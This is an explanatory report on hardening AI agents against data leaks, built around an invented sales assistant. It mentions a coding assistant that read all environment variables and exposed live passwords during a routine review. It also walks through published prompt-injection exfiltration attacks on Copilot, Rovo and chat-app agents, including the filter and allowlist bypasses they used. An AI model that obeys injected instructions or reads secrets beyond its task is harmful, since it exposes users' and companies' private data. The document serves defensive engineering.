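# Hardening AI agents against data leaks before exposure occurs

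## What it means to harden an agent before data is exposed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, such as functions for sending an email, querying a database or fetching a web page. Agents often need private data to do their work. For example, answering a question about an order requires looking up the order. Many agents also read text from strangers and can send text out, so a hidden instruction in what they read or a mistake by the agent can leak private data. Preemptive hardening means changing the agent before any sensitive data is exposed, to remove or narrow the routes by which the data could leak.

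The running example is an invented sales assistant. It reads a company's customer records and the enquiries that outsiders submit through a form on the company's website. It holds an API key, a secret string that identifies the company to another online service. Its developers have given it internal instructions, including how far it may discount a price. It can send email, fetch web pages and show formatted replies, with links and images, to the salesperson using it. This set-up is ordinary, and almost every part can contribute to a leak.

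### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run in a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

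Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to answer the morning's enquiries. The model outputs a request for the form entries, and the program fetches them and adds them to the prompt. The same happens with the customer record that matches the first enquiry. The model then outputs a request to send an email, with the address and text, and the program sends it.

To send an email, the model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary code then runs the tool or blocks the call. A developer can add a check to that code that is enforced regardless of what text the model produces.

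The context, meaning all the text the model sees at one step, keeps growing as the agent works. Bolin explains that in Codex, each prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Codex replaces the context with a shorter version only after the context passes a size threshold. A customer record that the sales assistant fetched for the second enquiry may therefore still be in the context when the assistant reads the ninth enquiry, which a stranger wrote.

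### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Web developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates commands from the material to work on.

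In the post's example, a recruitment system uses a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions that the model then follows into data the system reads, without needing access to the system itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "agent hijacking" when the injected text causes an agent to take harmful actions.

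Developers tag each piece of the prompt with its role, such as system instruction, user message or tool output, and model makers train their models to give some roles more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggests why. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only how the tags themselves changed the activations. They then applied it to real conversations in which they had put messages written in a user's style inside tool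 tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a command. Across four models, style outweighed the tag, and the classifier gave those messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and at most about 20% of being tool output.

The agent was also more likely to obey a command it misread in this way. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages in which they had planted a fixed command to upload a private file, and varied only the text around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% of the time when it registered as most user-like.

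The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. In another of their tests, six models usually resisted a standard planted command. Five obeyed it at most 2% of the time, and the sixth obeyed it 26% of the time. They attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns rather than to any understanding of where the text came from. If they are right, a good score against familiar attacks is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that most attacks the company knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but that a malicious email written like routine office correspondence, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests.

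Sources differ on how permanent the weakness is. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully curable, while Ye and colleagues treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem. Either way, anyone shipping an application now has to design it on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The worst case to plan for is therefore whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the business cannot tolerate the risk that remains after hardening, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

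OpenAI gives much the same advice, comparing agents to human staff. A company that lets support workers issue refunds expects some customers to deceive them, so its software caps the refunds. The cap limits losses even when a customer succeeds in deceiving a worker.

### Sources, sinks and leakage paths

A source is a place where sensitive data enters the application. The sales assistant has four: the customer records, the API key, the internal instructions and the web-form enquiries, which contain people's names and phone numbers. A sink is a place where data can leave the application or reach someone not entitled to it. Email and the formatted reply are both sinks. So is fetching a web page, because the request itself sends text to whoever runs the site.

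A leakage path is a chain of steps by which data can travel from a source to a sink. Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, write it as a sequence:

$$\ell = \langle s, v_1, \dots, v_k, \sigma \rangle$$

Here $s$ is the source, $\sigma$ is the sink, and each $v_j$ is an intermediate point the data passes through, such as a prompt, a stored memory or the argument of a tool call. Every point has a label listing the categories of sensitive data it may contain, such as personal data or credentials, and it inherits the labels of all the points that feed into it. Inheritance matters because models paraphrase, and a two-line summary of a customer record is still customer data even if it repeats none of the original wording.

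In the sales assistant, one such path runs from the customer database into the context, then into the body of an email sent to an outside address. Breaking any link closes that path, but another may run from the same record to a web request. A path found by reading code is only a candidate until a test run shows that data can travel along it.

OpenAI also uses the terms "source" and "sink", but its "source" is the attacker's way of influencing the system, such as a web page the agent reads. Here, such content is called "untrusted text", and "source" always refers to sensitive data. The enquiry form is both untrusted text and a source.

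OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, uses NIST's standard definition of the term, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Here the word has a slightly narrower meaning, the deliberate removal of data to a place an attacker can read. Exfiltration is one form of leakage, much of which is accidental.

Least privilege is the principle of giving each component only the access its task needs. The NIST glossary entry *least privilege* applies it to users and to the processes that act for them, and an agent is such a process. But an agent acts on text from several parties at once, so it is unclear whose needs should set the limit. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A sales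 assistant reading a stranger's enquiry would then have no more access than the company would give the stranger. This rule is strict and would prevent much of what makes such an assistant useful.

### Leaks with and without an attacker

Shukla and colleagues describe a typical attacker in this setting. The attacker can shape what the application reads by typing to it directly or planting text in an email, document or web page, but cannot access the source code, the model's weights or the internals of the running system. The attacker may first send harmless-looking queries to learn how the system fits together, then use that knowledge to target an injection. The researchers also treat the model as untrusted because it may comply with the injection. For the sales assistant, this attacker is anyone who can fill in the enquiry form.

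Other leaks happen without an attacker. A customer asks when an order will ship, and the assistant replies with the customer's whole record, including a salesperson's note about late payments. An assistant might also confuse two customers with similar names and email one of them the other's quote.

One case in Shukla and colleagues is close to the boundary. They built an assistant that monitors a mobile network, with a database password in its configuration text. Operational questions that looked benign could make the assistant reveal the password as a by-product of its reasoning and tool calls, even though they never asked for it. The researchers used these questions as a test attack, but an honest engineer could ask much the same ones.

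The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has made a similar distinction in a request for public comment on agent security. According to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, the request covers harm from adversarial data and compromised models and, separately, other harm that agents may cause.

A filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions does not protect the late-payment note, because there was no such instruction to find. If the assistant's database tool returns only the shipping date, the note stays private whether the question comes from an ordinary customer or an attacker.

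### Data loss prevention, detection and response

Organisations have long had data loss prevention (DLP) products to stop sensitive data from leaving. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* follows NIST in describing the field as programs that "detect and prevent the unauthorized use and transmission of sensitive data". Ordinary DLP software scans outgoing email and web traffic for known patterns, such as the format of a card number, or for fingerprints of confidential documents. It checks the data sent along these routes but does not change which routes are available.

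Agents make that judgement harder. Encryption and altered file formats already defeat some scans, and a language model rewords, translates and condenses text as part of its normal work, even when nobody is trying to evade a scan. Hardening starts earlier, with a check on whether the route for a leak needs to exist. For example, if a tool's code adds the API key after the model requests the call, the key need never enter the context, so the model has no key to put in an email.

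The two approaches overlap. ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Like DLP, Safe Url inspects data in transit, but OpenAI built it into the agent in advance, and it acts before the data leaves.

Detection and response come later still. NIST's *Detect, Respond to, and Recover from Data Breaches* (2023) covers this stage, and a separate companion guide covers identifying and protecting the data beforehand. David C likewise lists monitoring separately from secure design, and recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and failed calls may show up in the logs before one succeeds. Logging is worth doing, but it cannot bring back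 an email that the sales assistant has already sent.

### The narrow and the wide sense of hardening

In the narrow sense, preemptive hardening covers only changes developers make to source code and prompts before deployment. Shukla and colleagues define their project this way. They argue that most leaks come from recurring engineering faults, such as tools with too much access or credentials in prompts and logs, and that run-time controls alone leave those faults in the code. Their automated pipeline finds and patches the faults, then retests the application.

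In the broad sense, the term covers any limit that developers install beforehand, even one that takes effect only while the agent runs. One example is a list of the addresses to which the sales assistant may send email. Developers write the list before deployment, and the system checks it each time the model requests an email.

The two overlap, even within the pipeline itself. Besides patches, it produces machine-checkable rules for use at run time. It also adds a guard where an agent framework does not enforce strict argument types. The guard examines tool calls before they run and either redacts the prohibited content or blocks the call. Yet the abstract describes the reduction in leaks as achieved "without the need of continuous runtime policy enforcement". That is hard to reconcile with such a guard, unless the phrase refers only to a separate monitoring system.

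The narrow sense also groups together measures of very different strength. Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the sales assistant never to reveal the API key is a change before deployment, and it works only if the model complies. The address list operates at run time and does not depend on the model's compliance. Codex uses both kinds of measure. A message in its prompt describes the sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, and the sandbox applies whether or not the model follows the message. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

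From here on, this report uses "preemptive hardening" in the wide sense, to include code changes, prompt changes and run-time checks that are in place before sensitive data is exposed. The term excludes both alerts that someone reads after the event and retraining the model, which most teams that build on someone else's model cannot do.

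## The ways data gets out of an agent

Different leaks need different measures. For example, a list of permitted email recipients does not stop data from leaking through an image that loads in a reply or a screenshot in a public code repository. It therefore helps to sort leaks by channel, the route data takes from the application to someone who should not have it. For each channel, a defender needs to know what carries the data, who has to act before it leaves, and what kind of measure can stop it.

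Security researchers usually grade attacks by how much the victim has to do. A one-click attack works only if the victim clicks a link. A zero-click attack needs no click, but the victim usually still has to use the agent normally, because the attack can't begin until the agent reads the attacker's text.

Many of the best-documented cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email, chats and files. Researchers published an attack on it called EchoLeak in June 2025, followed by SearchLeak in June 2026 and ReLeak in December 2026. Each later attack worked after Microsoft had fixed the earlier ones. All three were demonstrations, and the published accounts name no victims.

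### Web addresses and images

A web address can carry data. If a model writes a customer's phone number into an address on an attacker's site, anyone who requests that address sends the number to the attacker. Someone has to click a link, but the program that displays the reply requests images automatically. Many chat windows accept Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, so a model can add an image by writing a line of text. If this happened in the sales assistant, the salesperson might see only a broken image.

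EchoLeak worked this way. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains disguised instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, then puts sensitive details from those files into the address of an image in its answer.

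Microsoft had several controls along this path. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the attacker's email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague, so it got through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual Markdown notation and missed an alternative that puts the address at the end of the text. The last control was a content security policy, which gives the browser an allowlist of the only domains a page may load images from. The browser refused to contact the attacker's domain, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives to prepare a preview. The browser could send its request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

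This kind of allowlist controls only the first site a request reaches, so anyone writing one for the sales assistant has to check whether each permitted site will forward requests elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Zenity Labs, a security research group, wrote that researchers had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months. If so, Microsoft's controls failed against methods its engineers could have tested for.

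Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack of the same name that needed one click from the victim. The link goes to Microsoft's own domain, so tools that screen for suspicious domains do not block it. It contains a search query, which Copilot's enterprise search treats as instructions. In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line into an image address. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes, so leaking one could help an attacker take over an account.

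Copilot had a safeguard that turned any formatting code in its answer into harmless text, but the safeguard ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so by then it had already requested the image. The content security policy again permitted a service that would forward the request, this time Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetches the picture at any address it receives.

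Varonis points out that the attack needed all of these weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it. Varonis advises developers to sanitize output as it is displayed, and to treat any allowlisted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data leaks.

In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presents three zero-click attacks from Cato AI Labs, the former Aim Labs team under a new owner. All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary request, but they differ in how the data leaves. One puts the data in an image address and again uses Bing to pass it on. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but required a click.

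The SearchLeak fix apparently left Bing usable as a relay. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the Bing image flaw on 15 November, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

Filters that look for particular notations can also miss others that have the same effect. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, examines a Copilot feature that previews web pages written by the model. The preview removed image tags, but a style sheet could still load a picture as a background, which provided one way around the filter. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's filter had likewise missed a second way to write a link. Finding such gaps is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test cases,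 analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

For many applications, the simplest measure is to stop loading outside images. The sales assistant could show its replies as plain text, with no images or clickable links, and the salesperson would lose little. This prevents leaks through images whatever notation the model uses. An application that needs images can load them from a fixed set of files that the developers control, without letting the model write any part of the address.

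### Link previews in chat apps

Many people use agents through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps often fetch the page to show its title and a small picture. This sends the same kind of request as a click, so it delivers any data in the link's address. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an agent that people can message on Telegram. With the default settings, a link in the agent's reply could send data out without the user clicking it.

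Blocking images in the company's own web page does not protect against this, because the request can come from the chat company's servers, where the page's content security policy has no effect. If the sales assistant's developers later connected it to Slack, they would add a sink without changing the code of its tools.

Turning off link previews for the agent's messages fixes this. OpenClaw has a setting for this on Telegram, and PromptArmor found that the test data stopped leaking once previews were off. The chat app has to offer the option, and the agent's developer has to use it. PromptArmor would like chat apps to allow different preview settings for each channel, so that a company could keep previews among colleagues and disable them where an agent posts. A link without a preview can still leak data if somebody clicks it.

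### Arguments passed to tools

An agent can also send data out directly by calling a tool. The data is in the call's arguments, such as the body of an email or the address of a page to fetch, and nobody has to act unless the tool requires approval.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows how easily developers can overlook a page-fetching tool as a way for data to leak. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including the task tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. In the demonstration, a user uploads a file containing a hidden prompt injection and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The injection causes Rovo to append text from tickets and documents to an attacker's URL, then open it with the page-fetching tool. The tool had no protection against URLs that the agent had constructed.

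The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting did not remove the tool for opening search results. A user who returned to the conversation later saw sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the leak. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. A reviewer should read the list of tools that the program gives the model, since a setting may disable fewer tools than its name suggests.

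An agent can leak data through email even when it writes only to its own user, a case where the obvious control, limiting who can receive the email, would seem unnecessary. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. The messages could contain outside images, and when the user opened a message, the mail program requested those images from addresses that contained the data. The only action the leak required from the user was opening a message from their own assistant.

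Most measures for this channel are egress controls, in which code outside the model restricts what data may leave and where it may go. For the sales assistant's email tool, that code could take the recipient from the enquiry the salesperson selected, so that the model never supplies an address, and send the body as plain text. The recipient rule stops mail to strangers, and plain text closes the image route that Cowork left open. Neither rule stops the assistant from including the wrong customer's details in an email to a permitted recipient. Preventing this requires limiting which records the assistant can read while it prepares the message.

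Human approval can help if the person sees the recipient, the full address and all of the content. A Rovo user who was asked only whether the assistant could open a web page would not have seen that the page's address contained confidential tickets.

### Code in a sandbox

Some agents write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Developers normally confine that code to a sandbox. If the sandbox can reach the internet, the code can send data out in a network request without further human action.

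ReLeak's second route used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in sandboxes. According to Antipov, Microsoft promised in its documentation that these sandboxes allowed no incoming or outgoing network traffic. The researchers nevertheless sent data from one directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-78501, on 17 September 2026. It scores 8.6 on the standard ten-point severity scale, up from an initial 7.4. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that they had the same flaw.

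AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, describes a gap between the documented block and what happened. Before trusting the block in another company's sandbox, a team should test it from inside the sandbox with harmless data. The test has to cover more than web requests, because a domain-name lookup can also carry data out.

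Network isolation can also fail if code escapes the sandbox. Rubrik Zero Labs, a security research team, escaped from Copilot's sandbox to the machine running it and found a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. It is therefore worth limiting what enters the sandbox as well as what can leave it. For example, a program that calculates average order size needs only the order amounts, so the agent can leave out the customers' names.

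### Saved files and shared links

A file can leak data even if nobody opens it. In ReLeak's third route, an injected instruction made Copilot write a link containing confidential data into a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that it created and saved in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services. When Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background, they requested the link, which sent the data out.

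Antipov reports that in Cato's tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. A control that monitors only the conversation would therefore have missed it. The request also came from Microsoft's servers, so controls in the employee's browser could not affect it. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124132, on 11 November 2026.

Cato says it knows of no customers affected by any of the three ReLeak attacks. Faisal's article attributes this statement to Microsoft in its subtitle but to Cato in its text, and AIAIAI.FYI attributes it to Cato. Cato is an outside research team and Microsoft runs the servers, so Cato's statement is weaker evidence than a search of Microsoft's own records would be.

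Developers can keep generated files from leaking data by removing outside references before saving, so that later processing has nothing to request. This applies to the sales assistant if its developers let it produce quotes as PDFs. They could build each quote from a fixed template and let the model fill in only the text fields, which the program would insert as plain text.

Willison notes that OneDrive can create download links that already include permission to open the file. Anyone with such a link can fetch the file without signing in, so an injection that makes an agent reveal the link exposes the whole document. Capping how much text an agent may send would not help, because the link is short however large the file is. Requiring the recipient to sign in does help, because a stranger can't open the file with the link alone. Developers can also have the tool return a file's internal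 identifier to the model and keep the working link out of the context.

### Memory and messages between agents

Some agents save notes from one conversation to use in another. Private data from one person's conversation can then reappear in someone else's, and an attacker's instruction can remain in the notes after the email or web page that carried it is gone. In either case, the leak doesn't happen until someone next uses the agent.

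Suppose the sales assistant saves a note that one customer received a large discount. Weeks later, a different customer asks for a quote, and the assistant mentions the earlier discount as a precedent. No attacker is involved, and every tool works as intended. If the assistant keeps a separate memory for each customer, the note cannot reach the second conversation.

Researchers have also used memory in deliberate attacks. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports on CoSnitch, another Varonis demonstration, which combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's lasting memory. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, tracked as CVE-2026-24301. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that poisoned memory was among four attacks researchers published within about ten days in July 2026. An application can reduce this risk by refusing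 to save text from strangers, or by storing the text's origin with it so that later steps still treat it as untrusted.

Messages between agents can also carry a stranger's instructions. If one agent reads the web form and another sends email, the first may pass on an instruction from the form in a message that appears to come from a trusted part of the application. The receiving program needs to know where the message's contents came from as well as which agent sent it.

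Constantin's article also describes an attack that worked because a program did not check who was making a request. Manifold Security found that a browser extension could forge a user's click on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The forged click could start one of nine built-in tasks and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, this happened silently. The attacking extension was ordinary software, but the missing check would be just as serious between two agents.

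### Answers shown to the wrong person

An agent's reply is itself a leak when it contains anything the reader isn't entitled to see. An ordinary question is enough to cause this. The network-monitoring assistant, for example, revealed its database password in answer to operational queries.

Access controls often fail to stop an agent from showing one customer another customer's records, because the company may give the agent a single account that can read them all. When a customer asks about an order, the database receives a request from the agent's account that doesn't identify the customer. If the prompt says to show customers only their own records, enforcing that rule depends entirely on the model following it.

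Code can enforce the same rule. The sales assistant's database tool could take the customer's identity from the login session and return only that customer's rows, whatever query the model sends. It should also return only the fields needed, as in the earlier shipping-date example. The check has to cover everyone who will see the reply, because an answer that is proper in a private conversation may expose data if the agent posts it in a group channel.

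Copilot reads data with the permissions of the employee using it, which helps keep one employee from reading another's files through the assistant. These permissions did not protect against EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to the files Copilot read and the leak happened afterwards, when Copilot's answer sent their contents elsewhere. An application therefore needs controls on sending data as well as permissions on reading it.

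### Logs and public repositories

Agents leave records of their work in logs, saved conversations, code changes and screenshots. Any of these can expose data if the wrong people can read them, even if no attacker has planted an instruction. The leak may last until someone happens to notice it.

In the largest reported case, coding agents placed more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). Some of the affected firms were in the Fortune 500. Coding agents can take screenshots to check that a change to an interface works. The screenshots help colleagues review the code but may also show real data, which makes this an easy mistake.

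Glow counted images, so one of an unfinished menu adds as much to the total as one of a customer table. The total also depends on how Glow separated agents' uploads from people's, and on whether it counted near-identical images more than once. The average is about 38 images per firm, which looks more like a repeated habit than a few isolated slips, although a handful of firms could account for most of the images. The count is still stronger evidence of actual harm than the Copilot demonstrations, because the images came from real companies and were open to the public, though it doesn't prove that anyone misused the exposed data.

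A secret scanner that searches code for text resembling a password will not catch sensitive data in a screenshot unless it can also read text in images. Teams can avoid this kind of leak by having agents test interfaces with invented records. They can also store screenshots privately and make the upload tool refuse to put images in a public repository.

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a second case, in which a coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review. When it could not find a configuration file, it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs and that developers often use to store passwords. The article's title refers to ten sessions in which the assistant read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and access tokens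 for a human resources system.

A count of ten such sessions cannot show how often coding assistants do this. The article has tags for NordLayer, a security vendor, and its AI Scout product, so the account probably comes from a company with a commercial interest in the problem. The confession in the headline adds little, because a model's description of its own conduct is generated text. A log of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

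This kind of leak is plausible, however often it happens. Listing all the environment variables is a common way to look for a missing setting, so an assistant might do it during a code review and collect passwords the developer did not expect it to read. The output stays in the context and may also be saved in transcripts. If another company hosts the model, the passwords leave the developer's computer before the assistant replies.

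A prompt-injection filter would not have prevented either leak. The assistant could run in an environment that contains only the settings its task needs, with live passwords kept elsewhere. The sales assistant's developers should remove customer details and keys before the program writes a log entry, because deleting them later does not erase copies that other people or systems have already made.

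### Matching measures to channels

Giving the agent less data to read reduces the damage from every channel. The table lists more direct measures for each channel.

| Channel | What carries the data | Who must act | Measures that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in replies | The image's address | Nobody, beyond using the agent | Block outside images; remove forwarding services from allowlists |
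| Links in replies | The link's address | The user, by clicking | Remove outside links; check addresses before opening them |
| Link previews | An address in a chat message | Nobody; the chat app fetches it | Turn off previews for the agent's messages |
| Tool arguments | An email body, recipient or web address | Nobody, unless the tool asks for approval | Remove unneeded tools; check arguments in code; send email as plain text |
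| Code in a sandbox | A network request | Nobody, once the agent runs the code | Block and test all network access; pass in only the data needed |
| Saved files | An outside reference in the file | Nobody; a server may process the file | Remove outside references before saving |
| Shared links | A link that grants access | Whoever obtains the link | Require sign-in; keep working links out of the context |
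| Memory and messages between agents | A saved note or a message | The next user or agent | Separate users' memories; record where text came from |
| Answers to the wrong person | The reply | The person asking | Check every reader's rights in code; return fewer fields |
| Logs and public repositories | A log entry, code change or screenshot | Whoever finds it | Keep passwords out of reach; use invented test data; restrict uploads |

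## Mapping the paths from sensitive data to the outside

To harden a particular application, a team has to find out which of these channels it has and what data can reach each one. The result is a map of the routes from sources to sinks. Making one takes four steps:

1. List every agent, tool, memory store and prompt.
2. Mark the sources, the sinks and every input that outsiders can write to.
3. Trace how data could travel from each source to each sink.
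4. Rank the routes by risk, so that the team closes the worst ones first.

### Taking the inventory

The team should list the tools the program sends to the model, since a setting can leave a tool in place, as it did in Rovo. The team should also record which arguments each tool accepts. Shukla and colleagues rate arguments by how much they can express. An order number can carry very little data out, while free text, a web address or a command can carry a lot.

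Tools can also reach data that nobody meant to give them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant with three agents. One passes requests to the others, one finds and reads news, and one uses a portfolio database, a stock-price service and a code interpreter. The database is the obvious source of sensitive data, but the test attacks also reached credential files in a folder that the interpreter shared with its host machine, an access token that the cloud provider issues to programs on that machine, and a private server that the web reader could open. An inventory therefore has to include the files, accounts and network addresses that each tool can reach.

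Unit 42 built the assistant in two agent frameworks and found that most of the weaknesses came from its design, not the framework. Some attacks needed no prompt injection, because a loosely written prompt did not rule out the attacker's request.

Inputs that outsiders can write to are also easy to undercount. For the sales assistant, they include the enquiry form and any web page the assistant fetches. They may also include the customer records, if customers can edit their own company name or delivery notes.

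### How labels spread

Shukla and colleagues describe an application formally as four sets:

$$\mathcal{A} = (\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{E})$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools, $\mathcal{M}$ the memory and $\mathcal{E}$ the one-way message links between agents. Each agent $a_i$ has a prompt $p_i$, the tools $T_i$ it may call and the memory $M_i$ it may access. The sales assistant has one agent, so $\mathcal{E}$ is empty, and the version mapped here keeps no memory between conversations.

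Each point $v$ has a label $\lambda(v)$, a row of $d$ zeros and ones with one position for each category of sensitive data. For the sales assistant, three positions are enough: personal data, credentials and internal instructions, in that order. A customer record has the label (1, 0, 0) and the API key has (0, 1, 0).

Inheritance follows this rule:

$$\lambda(v') \leftarrow \lambda(v') \lor \bigvee_{v \in \mathrm{pred}(v')} \lambda(v)$$

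Here $\mathrm{pred}(v')$ is the set of points that feed directly into $v'$, and $\lor$ is a logical "or" applied to each position separately, so a position becomes 1 if it is 1 at any of those points. The team repeats the rule until no label changes. The process always ends, even though an agent's tool results loop back into its context, because a position can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

The paper states that any point reachable from a sensitive source inherits its label, so its combining symbol, $\oplus$, cannot mean "exclusive or", as it often does. Under exclusive or, two ones would cancel, so an email that drew on both a customer record and an enquiry, each marked as personal data, would be marked as containing none.

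The "or" rule overstates what leaks, because a model does not use everything in its prompt. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in programs from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. Between 12 and 14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, so inheritance would mislabel the output for about one input in eight.

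The tool Sightline uses the model's attention (internal weights governing how much each position draws on earlier text) to decide which labels to drop. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed between 43.9 and 65.6% of the false ones. But that miss rate holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker's text may make them differ. Keeping every label is the better choice for a map made before deployment, because a false route takes only a few minutes to check, while a missing one stays open.

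### Nine routes through the sales assistant

The sales assistant's map has three sources (customer records, the API key and the internal instructions) and three sinks (email, web fetches and the formatted reply). The map includes the enquiries only as untrusted text, not as a fourth source, because they hold the same kind of personal data as the customer records.

If the developers put the API key in the prompt, all three sources feed into the context, which gets the label (1, 1, 1). Every sink takes its content from the context and inherits the same label, so all nine source-sink pairs are possible routes.

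Shukla and colleagues rank sinks by the severity of the operation, its exposure to user-controlled input and the sensitivity of the data. They sort the sinks into high, medium and low priority but don't publish a formula. Each score in the table is the product of these three factors, each rated from 1 to 3, which is one simple way to combine them. These scores only rank the routes, so a score of 18 doesn't mean a route is twice as dangerous as one that scores 9.

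| Route | Label at stake | Severity of sink | Exposure to outsiders | Sensitivity of data | Product | Does the job need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key to email | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | No |
| API key to web fetch | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | No |
| Customer records to email | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | Yes, for the customer's own order |
| API key to reply | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | No |
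| Customer records to web fetch | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Instructions to email | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Only to shape the offer |
| Customer records to reply | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes, for the salesperson |
| Instructions to web fetch | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Instructions to reply | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Only to shape the answer |

Email scores highest for exposure because the person who writes an enquiry also receives the answer, so data can leak without an injection. The reply scores lower for severity because it goes first to a salesperson, who may see customer records anyway. Some of these scores are debatable, since a company with legal duties towards its customers might rate their records as highly as the key.

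The last column shows what the team can do about each route. The team can completely close five of the nine, which have no legitimate use. Three of those five start from the key, and taking the key out of the context removes all three, because the context's label becomes (1, 0, 1). The team can only narrow the route from customer records to email, since answering customers depends on it.

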